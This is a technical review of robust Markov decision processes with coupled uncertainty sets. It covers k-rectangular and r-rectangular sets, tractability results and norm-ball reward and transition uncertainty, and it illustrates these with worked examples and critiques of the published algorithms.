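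For general k-rectangular sets, the decision maker has to work out which of up to k sets applies, which can be harder than noticing that something went wrong. The reply still holds when the scenarios come with clear signals or produce outcomes that barely overlap, but not when they differ only in degree. Suppose nature chooses an average demand of 10 or 12, and the number of customers again follows a Poisson distribution. The best guess from one day's count is wrong 42% of the time if the average is 10 and 35% if it is 12. The baker can't collect more data on the same parameters, because each state occurs at most once and each distribution nature chooses yields a single draw.

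Allowing for a few extra deviations doesn't fix this either. In LDST a false alarm uses up a spare deviation, but a baker who wrongly rules out the quiet season is left with a set that doesn't contain the true model. Ruling out a season only when the observed demand is very unlikely under every model in it would be safer, but then $x'$ would depend on a random outcome as well as on nature's choice, and the recursion would no longer apply as written.

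The method also requires the decision maker to see what nature chose for the actions they didn't take. This is possible in the bakery, where the day's demand shows what any other number of loaves would have cost. It's less plausible in Ou and Bi's motivating example for coupled uncertainty, a model of a patient's health in which genetics and disease traits affect the transitions from several health conditions at once. A doctor sees how the patient responds to the chosen treatment, but not how the patient would have responded to the others. A k-rectangular set might suit this problem if test results rule out types of patient along the way, but it doesn't if the doctor has to infer the type from one patient's progress.

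The grid approximation of a ball has the same problem, but more severely. To track the remaining allowance, the decision maker would have to see the size of the error in each visited state, which is far more information than the usual data provide. Without any observation of deviations, LDST becomes the non-adaptive problem, which is NP-hard, so the adaptive problem is tractable in large part because of the extra information.

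### Why the horizon is finite

The set $x$ describes the possible parameters of states the process hasn't reached yet. If the process could return to a state, nature would have to repeat its earlier choice there, because a single model from $\mathcal{U}$ has to fit the whole run. The decision maker would then need to remember the exact parameters of every visited state, not just which of the k sets applies to the unvisited ones. If those parameters can vary continuously, no finite augmentation of the state space is enough.

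With a finite horizon, you can avoid revisiting states by making a separate copy of each state for every stage, which multiplies the number of states by up to T. If nature may choose new parameters at every stage, as in adaptive LDST, k can stay small. But if all copies of a state must share the same unknown parameters, observing them at one copy reveals them at the others. Each possible value then leaves a different uncertainty set, so k is infinite whenever the parameters can vary continuously. The method therefore suits conditions that change from stage to stage, such as weather or daily demand, better than a fixed transition kernel estimated with error.

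An infinite horizon would need infinitely many copies. LDST avoids this because the remaining budget means the same thing at every stage, whichever states the process has visited. A general conditional projection, however, refers to particular future states. Grand-Clément and colleagues report that work on k-rectangular sets has covered only finite horizons.

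## How do other models of coupled uncertainty compare?

Joel Goh and colleagues introduced a kind of coupling in which states share their sources of uncertainty, and Vineet Goyal and Julien Grand-Clément showed how to find optimal policies for it. An r-rectangular set has r uncertain distributions over next states, called factors, and every transition distribution is a weighted average of them:

$$p(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,\qquad w^i\in\mathcal{W}^i.$$

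The weights $u_{sa}$ are known, and nature picks each factor $w^i$ from its own set. In a medical model, the factors could be three typical patterns of decline, and the weights would describe how much each combination of condition and treatment exposes a patient to each pattern. An error in one pattern affects every condition that involves it.

### When shared factors make no difference

Suppose the rewards depend only on the current state and action. Given a value function $v$, the worst-case choice of each factor minimizes $\sum_{s'}w^i(s')\,v(s')$. This sum doesn't depend on the current state or action, so a single choice of factors is worst for all states at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that a stationary policy, which depends only on the current state, therefore has the same worst-case return under the r-rectangular set as under its sa-rectangular hull. Ordinary robust value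 iteration then gives the exact answer.

This is a serious problem for the idea that r-rectangular sets are less conservative. Modelling the shared factors can still help with estimation. Suppose 100 states share one transition probability of about 0.5, and we have 100 observations from each. A 95% interval from one state's data is about ±0.10, and pooling all the data narrows it to about ±0.01. But a rectangular set that uses the narrower interval in every state gives the same guarantee, so the gain comes from having more data per parameter, not from the coupling.

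### When rewards depend on the next state

The condition on rewards excludes some ordinary problems. In the shop, for example, profit depends on sales and therefore on the next stock level. If the transitions were known, one could replace such a reward with its average over next states, but here the transitions are uncertain, so that average is too.

Coupling can then change the worst-case reward a great deal. For example, suppose a process has two states and no actions, and its next state is the first one with probability $p$, whatever the current state. It earns 1 when it stays put and 0 when it switches. The worst case is $p=0$ in the first state and $p=1$ in the second. The hull allows this combination, and the process then earns nothing. If $p$ has to be the same in both states, the average reward per stage after the first is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2.

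Computing the worst case in this version is NP-hard, even with a single factor and no actions. Let the states be the vertices of a graph, with a reward of 0 for moving along an edge and 1 otherwise, and let nature choose one distribution over next states for the whole graph. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest average reward nature can achieve is $1/\omega$, where $\omega$ is the size of the largest clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to each other. (The two-state example is a graph with one edge, so $\omega=2$.) Finding the largest clique is NP-hard, and so is computing $1/\omega$.

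A good policy may also need to depend on the past. In one example with two states, two actions and a shared $p$, the best stationary policy guarantees −1/3 per stage. A policy that uses one observed transition to estimate whether $p$ is above 1/2, and then always acts on that estimate, guarantees an average of −1/4 per stage after that transition.

### What "tractable" means in the 2024 theorem

The result that only s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are tractable for all rewards uses a narrow definition of tractability. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a set tractable if every stationary policy has the same worst-case return under the set as under the set's rectangular hull, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors. This definition concerns evaluating a fixed policy, which is useful by itself, as when Goh and colleagues compared the worst-case costs of two screening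 guidelines for colorectal cancer.

For compact sets and s-rectangular hulls, this definition is equivalent to a condition they call simultaneous solvability. Give each state $s$ any linear objective $V_s$. Some single kernel in the set must then minimize all of these objectives at once:

$$\bigcap_{s}\ \arg\min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\ \langle p_s,V_s\rangle\neq\emptyset.$$

If the set is also convex, it has to be a product. To see why, pick one corner from each state's own set of possible distributions, and choose objectives for which these corners are the only minimizers. The condition then forces the combination of these corners to belong to $\mathcal{U}$. Since this works for every combination of corners, convexity fills in the rest of the product. (A limiting argument deals with corners that no linear objective singles out.)

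There are exceptions among non-convex sets, but they aren't useful. For example, with two states that each have one uncertain probability, the set {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), (½,½)} isn't a product but still passes, because a worst case always occurs at one of the four corners.

When rewards don't depend on the next state, all the objectives come from one value function, which makes the condition easier to meet. The r-rectangular sets meet it, and so do larger families in which nature also chooses the weights separately in each state.

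The definition implies that coupling never improves a stationary policy's guarantee when the set is tractable in this sense. Gaining from coupling requires either policies that respond to nature's past choices or a way to compute the worst case without using the hull, and Mannor and his coauthors have tried both.

### The dispute over k-rectangular sets

In their 2025 paper, Kumar, Mannor and colleagues wrote that k-rectangular and r-rectangular sets are "either equivalent to s-rectangularity or non-tractable", citing the 2024 theorem. That is a fair summary for r-rectangular sets but wrong for k-rectangular ones. Grand-Clément and colleagues explicitly leave k-rectangular sets out of their analysis, and write that state augmentation solves finite-horizon k-rectangular problems efficiently. An earlier paper from Mannor's group, *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*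 (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023), also listed the 2016 work among the coupled problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

An uncertainty set that limits the number of deviations need not be equivalent to a rectangular one or satisfy the simultaneous solvability condition. Suppose the process visits two states in turn, each worth 10 normally and 0 if nature deviates, and nature can deviate only once. The worst-case total is 10, but it falls to 0 under the rectangular hull, which allows a deviation in both states, so the set isn't equivalent to a rectangular one. It also fails the solvability condition, because no model in the set is worst in both states. But this rules out only solving the problem through the hull, with a policy that observes just the current state. The policies in the 2016 paper also observe and remember nature's past choices, which makes the problem tractable when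 k is small.

If the decision maker can't see the deviations, the sentence is much closer to the truth, since even the non-adaptive LDST problem is NP-hard.

### One ball around all the rewards

The later approach from Mannor's group does not require that observation. It limits the total error by putting a single norm ball around the whole nominal model. The 2016 method could only approximate such a set.

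Gadot and colleagues assume that the transitions are known and the rewards lie within a distance $\alpha$ of their nominal values, $\|r-r^0\|_p\le\alpha$. One of their motivations is that reward models learned from human feedback are imprecise. A policy with occupancy measure $x$ has return $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. If nature lowers each reward by $e(s,a)$, the policy loses $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,e(s,a)$. For $p=2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this loss to $\alpha\|x\|_2$, and nature reaches the limit by making $e$ proportional to $x$. The worst-case return is therefore

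$$\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r^0(s,a)-\alpha\,\|x\|_2.$$

Nature lowers rewards most at the state-action pairs that the policy visits most, so spreading visits out reduces the penalty. For other $\ell_p$ norms, the penalty is $\alpha\|x\|_q$ with $1/p+1/q=1$. If $p=1$, nature puts the whole error on the most visited pair, much as it would under an LDST budget of one deviation of size $\alpha$.

Suppose there are two states with nominal rewards of 3 and 2.8, whatever the action. Let $\alpha=1$ and the discount factor be 0.9. The table compares two policies.

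| Policy | Discounted visits to each state | Nominal return | Worst case in the ball | Worst case in the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the first state | 8 and 2 | 29.6 | 21.4 | 19.6 |
| Even split | 5 and 5 | 29.0 | 21.9 | 19.0 |

The ball gives both policies a better guarantee than the hull does, and it reverses their order. Under the hull, every policy loses exactly 10, because the discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), so the robust policy is the same as the nominal one. In this example, the hull gives a more pessimistic forecast without making the policy more cautious, while the coupled set leads to hedging.

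Gadot and colleagues argue that rectangular reward uncertainty can make behaviour too conservative, for example by keeping a self-driving car from approaching its destination. With an sa-rectangular set, this happens only if some rewards are more uncertain than others. They report that in their experiments, policies trained against the ball were robust and less conservative than those trained against rectangular sets.

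As in non-adaptive LDST, the problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. The possible occupancy measures $x$ form a convex set, and the worst-case return is concave in $x$, so standard convex optimization can find the best policy in problems of moderate size. Gadot and colleagues prove that some stationary policy is optimal. For larger problems, they give a policy-gradient method, which improves a policy in small steps.

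### One ball around all the transitions

For uncertain transitions, Kumar and colleagues consider all kernels $P$ with $\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta$, where $\hat P$ is the nominal kernel, and look for the one under which a fixed stationary policy performs worst.

Each allocation $b$, which limits the error at each state-action pair to $b(s,a)$, defines an sa-rectangular set. The ball is the union of these sets over all allocations with $\|b\|_p\le\beta$, so nature chooses an allocation and then solves a rectangular problem.

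In the rectangular problem, nature tries to lower the expected value of the next state. All pairs share the same value function, so it shifts probability in the same direction $k$ everywhere, away from valuable states and towards poor ones. Only the size of the shift varies. The worst kernel is then $\hat P-bk^\top$, which differs from the nominal kernel by a matrix of rank one. A standard formula for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change gives the loss in return:

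$$\lambda^*=\max_{b,\,k}\ \frac{\gamma\,\langle d,b^\pi\rangle\,\langle k,v\rangle}{1+\gamma\,\langle k,v_b\rangle}.$$

Here $d$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state, $v$ is the policy's value function, and $b^\pi(s)$ is the average error allowed in state $s$ under the policy. The term $v_b(s)$ is the discounted total of these errors along a run from $s$. All these quantities come from the nominal model. Nature gains by placing error in states the policy visits often. It also gains by steering the process towards states with a lot of error, which makes the denominator smaller.

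A small example has two states with rewards 1 and 0, one action, nominal transition probabilities of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and a random starting state. Its nominal return is 5. With $p=2$ and $\beta=0.2$, the worst-case return is 4.09 in the ball and 3.73 in its hull. In the ball, nature lowers the probability of moving to the rewarding state from 0.5 to 0.42 when the process is already in that state, and to 0.38 when it is in the other, where it then spends more of its time.

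Kumar and colleagues find $\lambda^*$ by bisection. To test a guess $\lambda$, they multiply out the fraction and check whether $F(\lambda)>\lambda$, where

$$F(\lambda)=\max_{b\,\ge\,0,\ \|b\|_p\le\beta}\|E_\lambda b\|_q$$

and $E_\lambda$ is a matrix computed from the nominal model. If $F(\lambda)>\lambda$, the true loss is larger than the guess. In the example, $F(\lambda)=0.18\sqrt{25+\lambda^2}$. A guess of 1.25 gives 0.93, so it's too high, and a guess of 0.625 gives 0.91, so it's too low. Further halving leads to 0.915. (Their Lemma 3.5 has the inequality the wrong way round, but Algorithm 1 uses the correct direction.)

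### Does this make evaluation efficient?

Twenty rounds of bisection reduce the error by a factor of about a million, but each round requires computing $F(\lambda)$, which is itself a difficult maximization. Kumar and colleagues argue that the known NP-hardness proof doesn't apply to their sets, because the proof needs many linear constraints and a ball has only one. This removes one reason to expect hardness but doesn't show that the problem is easy. In Appendix H, they describe the bilinear maximization behind $F$ as NP-hard in general.

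For $p=2$ they use a spectral approximation, which takes the eigenvectors of $E_\lambda^\top E_\lambda$, sets their negative entries to zero, rescales them and picks a promising one. They prove that this achieves at least half of the maximum squared norm, or about 71% of the norm. On a random matrix of dimension 1,000, it reached 51.64 in 0.17 seconds, while a general-purpose optimizer reached 54.25 in 314 seconds. The shortfall of about 5% is unsafe because underestimating $F$ understates the loss and so makes the guarantee too optimistic. Their convergence theorem assumes that $F$ is computed exactly.

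For $p=2$, dropping the constraint $b\ge 0$ avoids this problem. The kernel $\hat P-bk^\top$ is at distance $\|b\|_2\|k\|_2$ from the nominal one, so it stays in the ball even if $b$ has negative entries. The largest possible loss is still $\lambda^*$, and the bisection test gives the same answers. Without the constraint, $F(\lambda)$ is $\beta$ times the largest singular value of $E_\lambda$, which standard software computes quickly and accurately. Evaluation is therefore efficient for $p=2$, although the published algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

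All of this requires the ball to be small enough that every kernel in it has valid probabilities. If any nominal probability is zero, no positive radius qualifies. That rules out the token on a graph with missing edges and the shop, where stock can't rise by more than the order. Even when every transition is possible, the radius has to be tiny in a large problem. One of the experiments has 128 states, so some probability in each row is at most 1/128, or 0.0078. The stated radius is 0.01, so the ball contains some invalid kernels. The effect on the results is probably small, since nature spreads its error over 1,024 state-action pairs.

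The experiments use randomly generated MDPs with eight actions and compare four ways of finding the worst case, each given the same amount of time. Bisection with the spectral method found much larger losses than randomly sampling kernels or rank-one changes. A local optimizer applied directly to the formula for $\lambda^*$ did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. These tests show that the method finds bad kernels quickly. They don't compare policies trained against the ball with policies trained against its hull, so they don't show how much less conservative the ball is in practice.

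Kumar and colleagues propose improving a policy by computing its worst kernel, taking a gradient step against that kernel and repeating. Their bound on the number of iterations grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$, so halving the permitted error $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256. The bound holds only if the worst kernels are computed with increasing accuracy, which the spectral approximation can't guarantee. The method searches only stationary policies, although a policy that learns from past transitions can do better when the uncertainty is coupled.
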